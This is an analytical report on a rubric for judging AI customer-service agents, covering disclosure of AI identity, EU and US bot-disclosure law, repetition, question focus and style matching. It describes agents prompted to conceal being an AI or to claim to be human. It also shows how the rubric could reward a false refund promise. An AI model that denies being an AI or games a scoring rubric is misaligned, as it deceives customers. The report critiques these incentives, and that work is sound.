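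Gao and colleagues' prompt combines a human role with an instruction not to reveal that the agent is an AI, so it most resembles the prompts that produced almost no disclosure. An agent using it would probably conceal its identity nearly every time a customer asked. It is less clear how often the agent would claim to be human, because Gausen and colleagues' disclosure rates count both evasions and denials as failures. They also tested only single questions in English, on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and none of the example personas they describe is a complaints agent.

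The researchers propose that models should state what they are whenever someone asks directly, whatever role they are playing. They distinguish a role from an identity. A chatbot can truthfully answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", because it can tutor, but not to "Are you a human?" By this standard, an agent may act as a customer service representative without mentioning that it is an AI, as long as it answers honestly when asked. They prefer this to regular reminders because it preserves immersive conversations for people who enjoy them. They acknowledge that it does not help people who never think to ask. This is a fairly serious gap in customer service, where many customers will assume that a helpful reply came from a member of staff.

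### Sounding human and claiming to be human

A designer might defend criteria 1.1 and 1.2 on the grounds that customers prefer agents that sound like people. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human-like a text sounds by asking whether it is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". A small language model, GPT-2, supplies the probabilities, and the score is

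T = log(P₊ / P₋),

where P₊ is the probability of the text after the human pronouns and P₋ its probability after "it said". A greeting such as "Hello!" has a positive score, while a string of computer code has a negative one.

The researchers applied the measure to five datasets in which people, or in some cases models, had chosen between two replies. In all five, the preferred replies were slightly less human-like, by between 1% and 4%. For greetings, the preferred replies were slightly more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they trained a model to sound less human, raters chose its replies in 40% of comparisons and the original model's in 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some raters liked the original for being friendly. Others found the friendliness excessive, and one disliked an AI implying that it was sorry when it couldn't feel anything.

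These differences are small, and the data come from general-purpose chatbots, whose users mostly know they are talking to an AI. Cheng and colleagues note that people favour more empathetic language when they want emotional support, and an upset customer may be closer to that case than to someone asking for help with code. The study undermines the assumption that a more human chatbot is always better, but it doesn't show that a complaints agent should be cold.

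An agent's tone is a separate choice from whether it discloses that it is an AI. Xu and colleagues varied the two separately in their freight experiment, and human-sounding features such as interjections had the opposite effect to disclosure. The Portuguese brief recommends combining disclosure with a sociable style. The 28-point rubric already gives six points for natural language, under sincerity, sentence pattern diversity and transition naturalness, and an agent could earn all six after introducing itself as an AI.

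### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, a company that provides an agent that follows these instructions would now probably break the law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A company that builds a chatbot for its own use and runs it under its own name counts as a provider.

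The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act shortly before that date, giving some providers more time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. It did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS and the law firm COBALT point out.

The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but regulators and companies will probably follow them in the meantime. Several points bear directly on the two criteria:

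- The notice must come no later than the first interaction. This rules out the late disclosure that helped sales in 2019.
- A vague label such as "assistant" is not enough on its own, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions.
- The system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks about its nature, or when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused about it.
- One prominent notice is usually enough, but riskier settings are likely to need reminders. The Commission names complaints handling as one of them, alongside financial and health advice.

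The duty to disclose doesn't apply when the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only situations that leave almost no doubt. On that reading, it covers coding assistants for professional developers but not helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for a person's, even if the public knows that chatbots exist. An agent that scored 2 on both identity criteria would have trouble claiming the exception, because it earned those scores by making the AI hard to notice.

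A company can satisfy both the criteria and the law until the customer asks whether the agent is an AI. The judge reads only the transcript, so the company could display "You are interacting with an AI system" above the chat window and still get full marks for replies that never mention it. If the notice is instead in the agent's opening message, every conversation loses 2 points under criterion 1.1. Once the customer asks, the company can't satisfy both, because the rubric gives a 0 to the answer the Commission expects.

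The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. It doesn't cover a Chinese company's conversations with customers in China, where Chinese law applies.

In the United States, laws on bot disclosure vary by state. California passed the best-known one in 2018. Gros and colleagues summarise it as barring bots from misleading people about their artificial identity in commercial transactions or to influence a vote. A sales call fits that description better than a complaint about a meal the customer has already bought. Some critics at the time thought the law was badly drafted or too hard to enforce.

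Newer laws address customer service more specifically. According to Gomez, Utah has required disclosure since May 2025 when a customer asks, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and Maine requires it where a consumer could otherwise be misled. A stricter California law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 for businesses with revenue above $500 million. It bans their chatbots from posing as human and requires access to a person within 15 minutes. Some other disclosure laws, including California's SB 243, exclude bots used only for customer service. The rules differ on whether a company must disclose the AI without being asked, but Utah and the EU both require a truthful answer to a direct question.

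### A criterion that separates silence, evasion and denial

The present criteria give equal credit for not raising the subject of being an AI, avoiding a question about it, and claiming to be human. The experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues give companies a commercial reason only for not raising the subject. A better criterion would deduct nothing for that, deduct one point for avoiding a question, and award no points for claiming to be human. Most of its wording can come from the categories that Gausen and colleagues used for their models' answers.

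| Level | Level description | Example after "Are you a robot?" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whenever the customer asks whether the agent is a person, or clearly believes that it is, the agent says plainly that it is an AI. If neither happens, the agent may leave the subject alone. | "Yes, I'm an AI assistant. I can look at your photo and issue a voucher if the soup arrived cold." |
| 1 | The agent avoids the question or leaves the mistaken belief uncorrected, for example by changing the subject, joking or using a vague title, but never claims to be human. | "I'm Lucy from the support team. Let's look at your soup." |
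| 0 | At any point, whether or not the customer asked, the agent claims to be human, denies being an AI or invents human experiences. | "No, I'm a real person, and I'd be annoyed about cold soup too." |

The worst reply should set the score, so that an agent cannot deny being an AI for five replies and recover the points by admitting it in the sixth. Words such as "platform" and "system" no longer lower the score. A human first name doesn't count as a false claim by itself, but an agent that gives one when asked whether it is an AI is evading the question.

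The judge also needs a definition of what counts as asking whether the agent is an AI. Gros and colleagues collected more than 2,500 phrasings and still found many borderline cases. They counted "are you a nice person?" as a question about identity but treated "you sound robotic" as unclear without context. Customers with a complaint are perhaps most likely to write "Can I talk to a real person?" This is strictly a request for a transfer, though it suggests that the customer already suspects a bot. An agent that cannot transfer anyone can say so without mentioning what it is, but the reply "You already are" belongs at level 0. The level descriptions should include a few such examples, since a judge that sees the whole conversation can resolve cases that are unclear from a single sentence.

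A language model can probably apply these levels. Gausen and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-4o's classifications and human ones on a sample of answers, but each answer was a reply to a single direct question. Complaints are longer and messier, so a company would need to repeat the comparison on its own dialogues.

The larger difficulty is that most conversations will not test the criterion. Suppose that 3 of 80 simulated customers ask whether the agent is human. If it falsely says yes to all three and behaves well otherwise, its average is still 1.93 out of 2. The program should therefore report a separate average for the conversations in which the question came up. The test designers also need to make more customers ask, because none of the categories in Gao and colleagues' customer profiles makes a customer question whether the agent is a person.

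Criterion 1.2 could be dropped, because other criteria already reward natural phrasing. Where the law requires an opening notice, a program can check for the exact sentence on the screen or in the first message more reliably than a judge can. If the scores are simply added up, a false claim (level 0) would lose 2 of 28 points, the same as a clash of tone, so a company bound by Article 50 would do better to fail the whole conversation for it.

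## Repetition and focus on the latest question

Criteria 2.1 and 2.2 make up the dialogue quality dimension of the 28-point rubric. Content novelty (2.1) penalises repetition, and question focus (2.2) penalises replies that stray from the customer's latest question. Gao and colleagues describe the levels roughly as follows.

| Points | Content novelty (2.1) | Question focus (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No repeated structure, similar sentence patterns or repeated information in any reply | Strict answers to the latest question, with no regard for irrelevant history |
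| 1 | Minor repetition, such as terms or template phrases, but no duplicate core content | Partial answers to the latest question, with occasional mentions of old information |
| 0 | Heavy repetition, such as a direct copy | Replies unrelated to the latest question, such as a return to old topics |

Both criteria address real faults. In the invented soup conversation, the agent apologised twice in the same words and asked for a photo that the customer had already attached. But a judge that follows these descriptions literally will also penalise repetition that the customer needs and reminders about a complaint that is still open.

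### Four ways to repeat oneself

Suppose an agent has written, "I'm sorry, but I can't refund money. I can only issue a voucher." A later reply could repeat the wording, the sentence pattern, the information or the move (what the reply does for the customer, such as apologising, asking or explaining).

| What recurs | Example of a later reply | Likely score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same two sentences | 0 |
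| Sentence pattern | "I'm sorry, but I can't resend the meal. I can only report the problem." | 1 |
| Information | "Vouchers are the only compensation available to me." | 0 or 1 |
| Move | "My apologies again for all this trouble," as a third apology | 1 or 2 |

The judge has to guess how to score old information in new words and repeated moves, such as apologies. Old information in new words doesn't deserve a 1, because that level rules out duplicate core content, but it also isn't a direct copy, which is the example given for 0. The level descriptions don't mention moves, so a third apology could pass as novel if its wording is new.

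The rubric that Gao and colleagues used for training comes closer. Under one principle, a reply scores 0 if it is stuck in a loop of apologies or redundant questions after the customer has provided enough information. Under another, on general quality, a reply scores 0 if it repeats earlier phrasing exactly, such as the same apology three times in a row. In a published training example, three consecutive replies apologise in different words, and the judge gives each full marks for general quality.

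Models repeat conversational moves, such as validating feelings, asking a question or giving advice, more than people do, at least in emotional support. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise ten such moves and applied them to 322 conversations between people and older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and 50 conversations between people. A model that used a move in one reply used it again in the next with a probability of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters.

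Some of this difference arises because models use certain moves so often. They gave advice in 64% to 89% of replies, so advice would often recur by chance. But the models were also much more likely to use a move if they had just used it, whereas for people the previous reply made little difference. Users were somewhat less willing to come back after more repetitive conversations (a correlation of −0.29). Complaints call for different moves, and the models are old, so these rates may not apply to a food-delivery agent.

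### Why long conversations lose points

An agent scores 2 points only if every reply differs from every earlier one in structure, sentence pattern and information. A conversation with n replies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of replies, so two replies make 1 pair, six make 15 and ten make 45. If each pair independently has a 3% chance of sharing a noticeable pattern, the chance of at least one match is 3% with two replies, 37% with six and 75% with ten. An agent that is equally careful throughout will therefore score worse on average in longer conversations. It may also lose points for the same repetition under conciseness and sentence pattern diversity.

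Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, similarly found that arguments in eight-turn debates between four recent models became more similar to earlier ones as the number of earlier arguments grew. Lai also ran the comparison with a fixed number of earlier arguments, either five or ten, to check that this growth didn't explain the other results. Fixing the number of earlier arguments would make novelty scores fairer across conversations of different lengths.

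Gao and colleagues' judge probably didn't apply the 2-point description for content novelty literally. Their best agent averaged 27.43 points with the harder customers, losing only 0.57 points per conversation across all fourteen criteria. Even if content novelty accounted for the entire loss, at least 43% of the conversations must have received full marks for it. The food-delivery conversations they print have six or seven replies each, and it is hard to write that many about one cold dish without reusing a structure or a fact. The judge's leniency is sensible here, but a stricter judge could give much lower scores with the same rubric.

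### Repetition that helps the customer

Before issuing a voucher, a careful agent might write, "So you'd like a voucher for the cold soup, and the bread was fine. Shall I go ahead?" This repeats what the customer has already said, but gives them a chance to correct a misunderstanding. The level descriptions compare replies with "historical content", which could include the customer's messages, so a judge could take off a point for the confirmation.

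Rules also need repeating. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, hears that the agent can't give one, and asks again. The latest question is now the same as the old one, so a truthful answer has to contain the same information. The agent has three main options:

- It can repeat that it cannot refund money. This earns 2 for question focus but 0 or 1 for content novelty.
- It can change the subject, which earns 2 for novelty and 0 for focus.
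- It can promise a refund. This is new and answers the question, so it earns all 4 points here, although the false promise can lose up to 4 points under other criteria.

The honest answer loses 1 or 2 points, so with a strict judge it at best ties with changing the subject. This should come up often, because most customers in the harder mix insist on a full refund and reject alternatives.

### Counting repeated word sequences

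A program can detect copied wording without a judge. Word-overlap measures such as BLEU need a model answer, but a program can just as easily compare a reply with the agent's own earlier ones. Let Gₜ be the set of three-word sequences in reply t. The share of them that the agent has used before is

overlap(t) = |Gₜ ∩ (G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₜ₋₁)| / |Gₜ|.

The top of the fraction counts the sequences in reply t that also occur in any earlier reply, and the bottom counts all the sequences in reply t. A score of 0 means that every sequence is new, and 1 means that none is. For example:

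- Reply 1: "I'm sorry your soup arrived cold. Please send a photo of the soup."
- Reply 2: "I'm sorry for the trouble. Please send a photo of the soup."

If the program ignores capitals and punctuation, reply 2 has twelve words and therefore ten three-word sequences. Five of them, from "please send a" to "of the soup", also occur in reply 1, so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5.

The count gives the same result every time and shows exactly which words recur. It will find a stock phrase repeated eight replies later, which a judge might overlook in a long transcript. In the Microsoft test by Hashemi and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of redundancy were typically off by 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The network reduced the error to 0.43 and raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.28, but it used the answers to all nine questions, so the improvement doesn't show that the judge could recognise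 repetition. Newer judges are probably better at recognising it. The redundancy question also covered unnecessary detail, which may be harder to judge than repetition alone.

The count's main weakness is that it misses paraphrases. If reply 2 were "Could you share a picture of your meal?", none of its six sequences would occur in reply 1, even though the agent is making the same request. A judge would probably notice the repeated request. The count also doesn't distinguish useful repetition from needless repetition. If a customer asks the agent to repeat a voucher's expiry date, the right answer may have an overlap of 1.

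In Zhan and colleagues' results, whether models appeared more repetitive than people depended on the measure. The overlap in word pairs between consecutive replies was 0.02 for people and 0.09 to 0.12 for models. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was almost the same for both, at 0.87 for people and 0.86 for models. Comparing meanings would therefore have missed that the models repeated moves. To detect this, a program needs to label the moves in each reply and count how often they recur.

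Lai's measure is meant for repeated information. One model extracts the claims from each turn, and another converts every claim into a list of numbers, such that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. For a turn with n claims,

similarity = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n,

where each r is a claim's similarity to the closest claim from any earlier turn. Such a measure might well match "send a photo" with "share a picture". But its scores agreed only weakly with human labels for individual pairs of claims, although the pairs with the highest scores did include more real repetition. Lai therefore treats it as a way to monitor averages. It can't distinguish a useful refinement from a redundant restatement, and it gave higher scores in Chinese than in English by about 0.05, so a company working in both languages couldn't safely use one threshold for both.

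Simple rules can detect more than copied wording. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses them to flag exact repetition, near-duplicate sentence frames and messages that don't advance the conversation. The messages come from simulated users in a test of agents, and a language model checks each one and rewrites it if necessary. The rules flagged 41.2% fewer defects in the rewritten messages than in the originals, and people preferred the rewrite in 63.3% of 120 pairs. A company could run a similar check on an agent's replies before customers see them.

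### Changing the subject and returning to it

An agent can lose focus by drifting off topic, such as recommending a dessert to someone complaining about soup, or by returning to a settled point, such as a photo it has already accepted. Returning to an unsettled point is different, because the complaint can't be resolved until someone does. The 0-point description for question focus doesn't make this distinction and gives "returning to old topics" as its example. In the 2-point description, agents should ignore only irrelevant history, but the word "irrelevant" is missing from the other levels.

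Suppose an agent has asked for a photo of the cold soup. Before sending it, the customer asks, "Can I use a voucher at any restaurant?" On a literal reading, four possible replies would score as follows.

| Reply | 2.1 | 2.2 | Total out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, at any restaurant in the app." | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "Yes, at any restaurant in the app. To see whether I can issue one, I still need the photo of your soup." | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
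| "I still need the photo of your soup." | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| "Our desserts are half price today." | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The reply that answers the question and mentions the photo is the most helpful, because the customer learns what has to happen next. Yet it scores lower than the answer alone, and possibly no higher than the advertisement. The reminder alone scores lower than the advertisement, even though the reminder concerns the customer's complaint and the advertisement doesn't. The companion logic rubric has the opposite effect, because it requires the agent to collect information before deciding.

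The phrase "latest question" is also a problem, and "latest message" would be clearer. Customers often ask two things in one message, and a judge might think the agent only needs to answer the last. Some messages don't ask anything. In Gao and colleagues' pudding conversation, the customer sends six messages without a single question.

None of the fourteen criteria directly rewards an agent for remembering what the customer said earlier. An agent that could read only the latest message might do quite well on question focus. Its poor memory would lower its score only indirectly, for instance if it asked for the photo again and the judge counted that as repetition.

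### Evidence from longer conversations

Memory and consistency deserve attention because models often do worse later in a conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) studied a negotiation exercise with 23 exchanges. At each step, participants compared a line from a human-written script with one that a small Llama 3 model generated from the conversation so far. Each of the 38 participants rated about half of the exchanges.

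The two sets of replies had similar average quality, but the scripted ones improved over the conversation while the model's got worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's quality rating fell by 0.029 points per exchange relative to the script's, or about 0.64 points between the first exchange and the last. For maintaining context, rated from 1 to 3, the relative decline was 0.020 points per exchange, or 0.44 in total. Participants seemed to care about context, as their context ratings correlated with their overall quality ratings (r = 0.57).

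This evidence comes from one scenario and a small model, and the scriptwriter knew how the conversation would end. Lu and colleagues used a model judge to repeat the comparison in three other scenarios. They found a trend in the same direction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067).

Gholami and colleagues tested nine models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, on 2,620 conversations. Each conversation begins with a vague request, such as asking when a big game is. When the agent asks, the simulated user gives details such as the team and the month, and then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. The best model resolved 69.6% of requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of conversations.

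A model with a constant 69.6% chance of success on each request would complete all three only 34% of the time (0.696³), so the second figure is weak evidence of a decline. Better evidence is that all nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. The models may have lost context, or the follow-ups may have been harder, since they were different requests and the simulator made them up as it went along.

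Judges also have trouble with conversations. Without rated examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall scores correlated at 0.52 with those of Lu and colleagues' participants. The correlation was 0.63 for human-written replies but zero for model-written replies. The zero is more worrying for customer service, where a model writes all of the agent's replies. Adding six rated examples to the prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.66 and largely fixed the problem with model-written replies.

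Training a judge on expert scores can help even more. For *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts scored messages 0, 0.5 or 1 for consistency with the conversation so far. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave exactly the same score as the experts 44% of the time before training and 86% afterwards. The messages came from the user's side of real conversations, so a company would need to test the judge on agents' messages before using it to score them. The final evaluation in *MUSE* used a single relevance measure that penalises both topic drift and mechanical repetition. A low score doesn't show which fault occurred, so Gao and colleagues were right to use separate criteria.

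Judges may also do better with more specific criteria. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, people and models graded responses against criteria written for each conversation. Chance-corrected agreement between the people and six model judges ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. For the soup complaint, a criterion might be "The agent does not ask for the photo again after the customer has attached it." This is easier to check than whether the whole conversation is novel, but someone has to write such criteria for each test case.

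### Levels for needless repetition and unfinished business

Better level descriptions would penalise repetition only if it is needless and would let the agent return to open points.

| Level | Content novelty (2.1) | Question focus (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anything the agent repeats has a purpose, such as answering a repeated question, confirming a detail or reminding the customer of an open point. | Each reply deals with everything in the customer's latest message. The agent may also return to open points, and it leaves none unaddressed at the end. |
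| 1 | The agent needlessly reuses phrases, sentence patterns, information or moves, but every reply still adds something useful. | The agent deals with only part of a message, brings up a settled point again or never returns to an open one. |
| 0 | The agent asks for something the customer has already provided, or a whole reply needlessly repeats earlier ones. | At least one reply ignores the customer's latest message, whether the agent drifts off topic or goes back to an old point. |

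With these levels, the reply that answers the voucher question and mentions the photo earns all 4 points. The reply that only answers the question earns 4 if the agent comes back to the photo later and 3 if it doesn't. An agent that has to refuse a second refund request no longer loses a point for repeating an accurate answer. The designer could still ask for new wording the second time, since a customer who repeats a question may not have understood the first answer.

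To score repetition, a program could list the word sequences that recur, and the judge could decide whether the customer needed them repeated. The program could compare each reply with only the previous five, to avoid penalising long conversations. It should check requests for information against the whole conversation, however, because being asked for the same photo again is just as annoying after ten replies as after one.

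## Matching the customer's style

Criterion 3.1 of the 28-point rubric, language style matching, rewards an agent for writing the way the customer writes.

| Points | Level description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A complete match with the customer's style | An informal reply to a customer who writes colloquially |
| 1 | A moderate match | A semi-formal reply to a formal customer |
| 0 | A severe clash of styles | Everyday language in reply to a customer who uses professional terms |

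The example for a score of 0 is a strange choice, because experts can usually cope with a reply in everyday language, whereas jargon can confuse a beginner. The example also concerns technical vocabulary, which the criterion on the customer's knowledge level (7.2) already covers.

### What "style" includes

The three examples cover only formality and vocabulary, but a judge could reasonably include much more. If a customer writes, "soup stone cold AGAIN 😡 sort it out mate", a complete match could involve six features.

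| Feature | What the customer does | What copying it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | Writes casually, without punctuation | A relaxed reply with contractions |
| Vocabulary | Says "stone cold" | "Stone cold" instead of "temperature issue" |
| Sentence length | Writes eight words | A reply of about eight words |
| Emotional tone | Is angry | An angry reply |
| Dialect | Says "mate" | "Mate" in return |
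| Emoji | Uses an angry face | An angry face in return |

This customer might well appreciate a relaxed reply that mentions stone-cold soup, but not an angry one. The level descriptions don't specify which features of the customer's style the judge should count.

In practice, Gao and colleagues' judge seems to have ignored message length or given it little weight. In the published conversation about the cold pudding, the customer's messages average about 6 words and the agent's replies about 33. The customer writes "Just tell them it was cold", and the agent's reply includes "Thank you for bringing this to our attention." The conversation scored 28 out of 28, so the judge must have given it 2 points for a complete style match.

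### Communication accommodation theory

The idea that matching helps comes from communication accommodation theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles developed. According to the theory, people adjust their speech either towards the other person's way of speaking (convergence), for example by softening an accent, or away from it (divergence). Montgomery College's *Communication Accommodation Theory* explains that the theory also covers how listeners interpret and evaluate these adjustments. A customer may take convergence as a sign of attention and trust the agent more, or may take it as mockery. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that more matching is always better.

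The study closest to Meituan's setting supports some matching. *The Impact of Dialogue Dynamics in Online Service Resolution* (Villarroal Ordenes, Grewal and colleagues, 2019) examined how employees handle complaints in digital channels. Complaints with more negative language were harder to solve, but employees who used dominant language and matched the customer's linguistic style could improve the customer's perception that the complaint was resolved. Using dominant language departs from simply following the customer's lead. The benefit also concerns perceived resolution, which a company should check separately from whether the customer got a voucher.

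Other service research suggests that the right style depends on the stage of the conversation as well as on how the customer writes. *When Language Matters* finds that warm language and task-focused language each help at some moments in a service conversation and can do harm at others. Its two field datasets suggest that employees would benefit from being warmer at the start than they are now. This advice applies to cold customers as well as friendly ones.

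Customers may also prefer replies in a different style from their own. In *RESPONSible Service*, a thesis on chatbot language, de Bigontina (2025) reviews earlier research and notes that older customers may prefer a more formal approach and dislike informal greetings. The friendliness of American service staff can strike British customers as insincere. A 70-year-old who types "soup cold" on a phone may simply find typing tiresome, and may still prefer a formal reply.

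*Mind the Style* (2026) varied a chatbot's style in a short navigation task and found no clear sign that users adopted it, judging by measures such as message length and positive vocabulary. It concludes that a chatbot's style may affect how people rate the communication without changing how they write. This gives little support to the idea that a calm agent would make an angry customer calmer by example.

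### The language style matching formula

Researchers often measure convergence by counting function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. *The influence of firm's feedbacks on user-generated content's linguistic style matching* explains that these words reflect the style of a text, while nouns and adjectives reflect its content. For one class of function words, the score is

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001),

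where a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to the class. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses the class at all. *Effective Prediction and Important Counseling Experience for Perceived Helpfulness* applies the formula to prepositions in online counselling.

If prepositions make up 12% of a customer's words and 8% of the agent's, the difference is 4 and the sum is 20. The score is 1 − 4/20.0001, or about 0.80. Equal percentages give 1. Researchers then average the scores across word classes, usually eight or nine.

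The formula ignores most of the features in the table above, including emoji, emotional tone and most vocabulary. "You are a hero" and "You are a fool" have the same function words, so swapping one for the other would not change an agent's score.

It also works badly for short messages. The pudding customer's second message, "Just cold. Not warm like it should be", contains no articles. The agent's next reply has three in 31 words, or 9.7%, so the score for articles is almost exactly 0. The score would be the same if the reply had one article or ten, because when only one speaker's rate is zero, the difference between the rates equals their sum. A program should therefore pool all of the customer's messages before counting, though the pudding customer wrote only 38 words in total.

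Finally, the formula is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the agent adapted to the customer, the customer adapted to the agent, or both wrote that way from the start.

### Models already match more than people do

A directional measure can show who adapts to whom. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, takes how often a speaker uses a feature just after the other person has used it and subtracts how often the speaker uses it overall. If 30% of an agent's replies contain a negation such as "not", but 51% of its replies to customer messages with a negation do, the score is 0.21. A score of 0 means no adaptation.

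Blevins applied this to real English conversations with ChatGPT and to two collections of conversations between people.

| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday conversation to each other | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People giving technical support to those asking for it | 0.020 | 0.103 |

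ChatGPT adapted about twice as much as its users on function words and three times as much on nouns. The gap is even wider in the last row, which is the closest to customer service. Criterion 3.1 may therefore encourage something that models already do too much. Part of the gap in nouns probably comes from content, since a model answering a question about pudding will use the word "pudding".

The ChatGPT versions were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may overdo it less. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models write replacements for one speaker's lines in existing dialogues. In 62.5% of comparisons, the models matched the length of the previous message significantly more closely than the original human lines did. But models trained to follow instructions generally adapted less than those without that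 training, and larger models adapted somewhat less than smaller ones.

### A five-level rubric for formality

A rubric can score each feature of style separately. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model play 50 users, each of whom chatted with an assistant over ten sessions. After every reply, the simulated user scored it from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. These include emotional adaptation, reply length and formality matching, which covers slang and emoji.

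The rubric illustrates the five levels of formality matching with replies to a user who has just watched a comedy and writes "lmao".

| Level | Level description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A natural continuation of the user's tone | Slang, a text smiley and jokes about the film |
| 4 | Mostly in line with how the user talks | "Oh man, that movie is hilarious!" |
| 3 | Passable but a little off | "That's a funny movie! I like that one too." |
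| 2 | An uncomfortable mismatch | A formal note on the film's director and release date |
| 1 | A jarring mismatch | "Yes, that movie is really funny. Which scene did you like most?" |

The five levels allow finer distinctions than Gao and colleagues' three, but the examples are out of order. The reply at level 1 is much less formal than the one at level 2 and hardly differs from the one at level 3. A judge that relied on the examples could give a neutral, friendly reply either a 1 or a 3.

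Scoring each style feature separately is more useful than giving a single style score. GPT-5 averaged 4.04 for formality and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.81, but for length GPT-5 averaged 3.49 and Claude 3.95. The margins of error overlap slightly, so neither ranking is certain. Still, a developer can see from these scores that GPT-5's replies need shortening more than they need a change of tone. A single style score would hide these differences, putting the two models within about 0.1 points of each other.

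The top level for emotional adaptation requires the assistant to understand the user's emotion and show empathy or excitement that suits the situation. This is much the same as copying the emotion when a user is thrilled about a university place, but the assistant can empathize with an angry user without replying angrily.

### Style-similarity models

A style-similarity model compares two texts without a rubric. Like Lai's measure of repeated claims, it converts text into lists of numbers, but its training gives texts by the same author similar lists even when their topics differ. A program then calculates the cosine similarity of the lists u and v,

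similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|),

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) uses this to guess which of two continuations of a text a person wrote, by choosing the one closer in style to the original.

Liu and colleagues used such a model to check whether their simulated users wrote like the real users they imitated. The average similarity was 0.753, compared with 0.718 for GPT-4o. The last stage of training slightly lowered the similarity, from 0.761 to 0.753, while a model judge's score for natural language rose from 0.939 to 0.962, so the two methods evidently measure different things.

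Copying a customer's style is the right goal for a simulated customer, but not for an agent. An agent could get the highest similarity score by writing exactly as the customer would, including any insults. The score also doesn't show which features of style differ. But it is consistent, like a count of repeated word sequences, so it could help find conversations in which an agent's style suddenly changes.

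### Do judges' style scores match people's?

Agreement rates can make a model judge look better at scoring style than it is. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a model judge labelled stories for qualities such as completeness, genre, style and tone. Across all labels, the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. For genre, style and tone, the judge agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other. However, the researchers compared the judge with the annotators' combined verdict, which evens out individual differences, but compared the annotators directly with one another.

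*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each of 42 judges, and a human rater, with the same average of two other people's scores. On subjective rubrics, the judges reached only 58% to 66% of the human level of agreement, even though they agreed with one another as much as people did. The tests covered eight languages in two Indian benchmarks, so the gap may be smaller for English. But a company that checks one judge's style scores against another judge's could easily be falsely reassured.

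Training on expert scores helps here, as it did for consistency. Liu and colleagues also trained their small judge to score how human the users' messages sounded in tone, slang and sentence structure, and its exact agreement with the experts rose from 44% to 84%. Sounding human differs from matching a particular customer's style, so criterion 3.1 would need its own expert scores. Those scores should also reveal whether the judge gives higher scores to certain styles regardless of the criterion.

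According to *Language, agency, and deliberation*, speakers and even trained observers don't reliably notice function-word matching, so neither people nor language-model judges should be expected to agree closely with the formula that measures it.

### Customers an agent shouldn't copy

The wording "completely matches" leads to wrong scores for several kinds of customer. In the invented examples below, the last column shows the score the better reply would get if the judge took criterion 3.1 literally.

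| Customer's message | A complete match | A better reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you people stupid? Soup was STONE COLD." | "Are YOU stupid? Send a PHOTO." | "I'm sorry, it shouldn't have been stone cold. Could you send me a photo?" | 0 or 1 |
| "Soup is come cold. I want money return." | "Sorry soup is come cold. I not can money return." | "I'm sorry the soup was cold. I cannot return your money. I can check if a voucher is possible." | 1 |
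| "Ma soup wis pure freezin, so it wis." | "Aw naw, that's pure terrible, so it is." | "Oh no, sorry about the freezing soup. Could you send me a photo?" | 1 |
| "Soup cold. Fix it." | "Send photo." | "Sorry about that. Please send a photo and I'll see what I can do." | 1 |

Gao and colleagues don't want their agent to copy a customer's anger. Their training rubric rewards it for mirroring the positive tone of a highly cooperative customer. With a highly uncooperative customer, the agent should quickly calm the situation and firmly refuse unreasonable demands. An agent that learned this well would lose points if criterion 3.1 were read literally.

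When a customer is writing in a second language, the agent should use short sentences and common words, even if the result is more formal than the customer's message. Copying the customer's mistakes would be insulting and hard to read, and casual native English may confuse a learner with idioms such as "sort it out".

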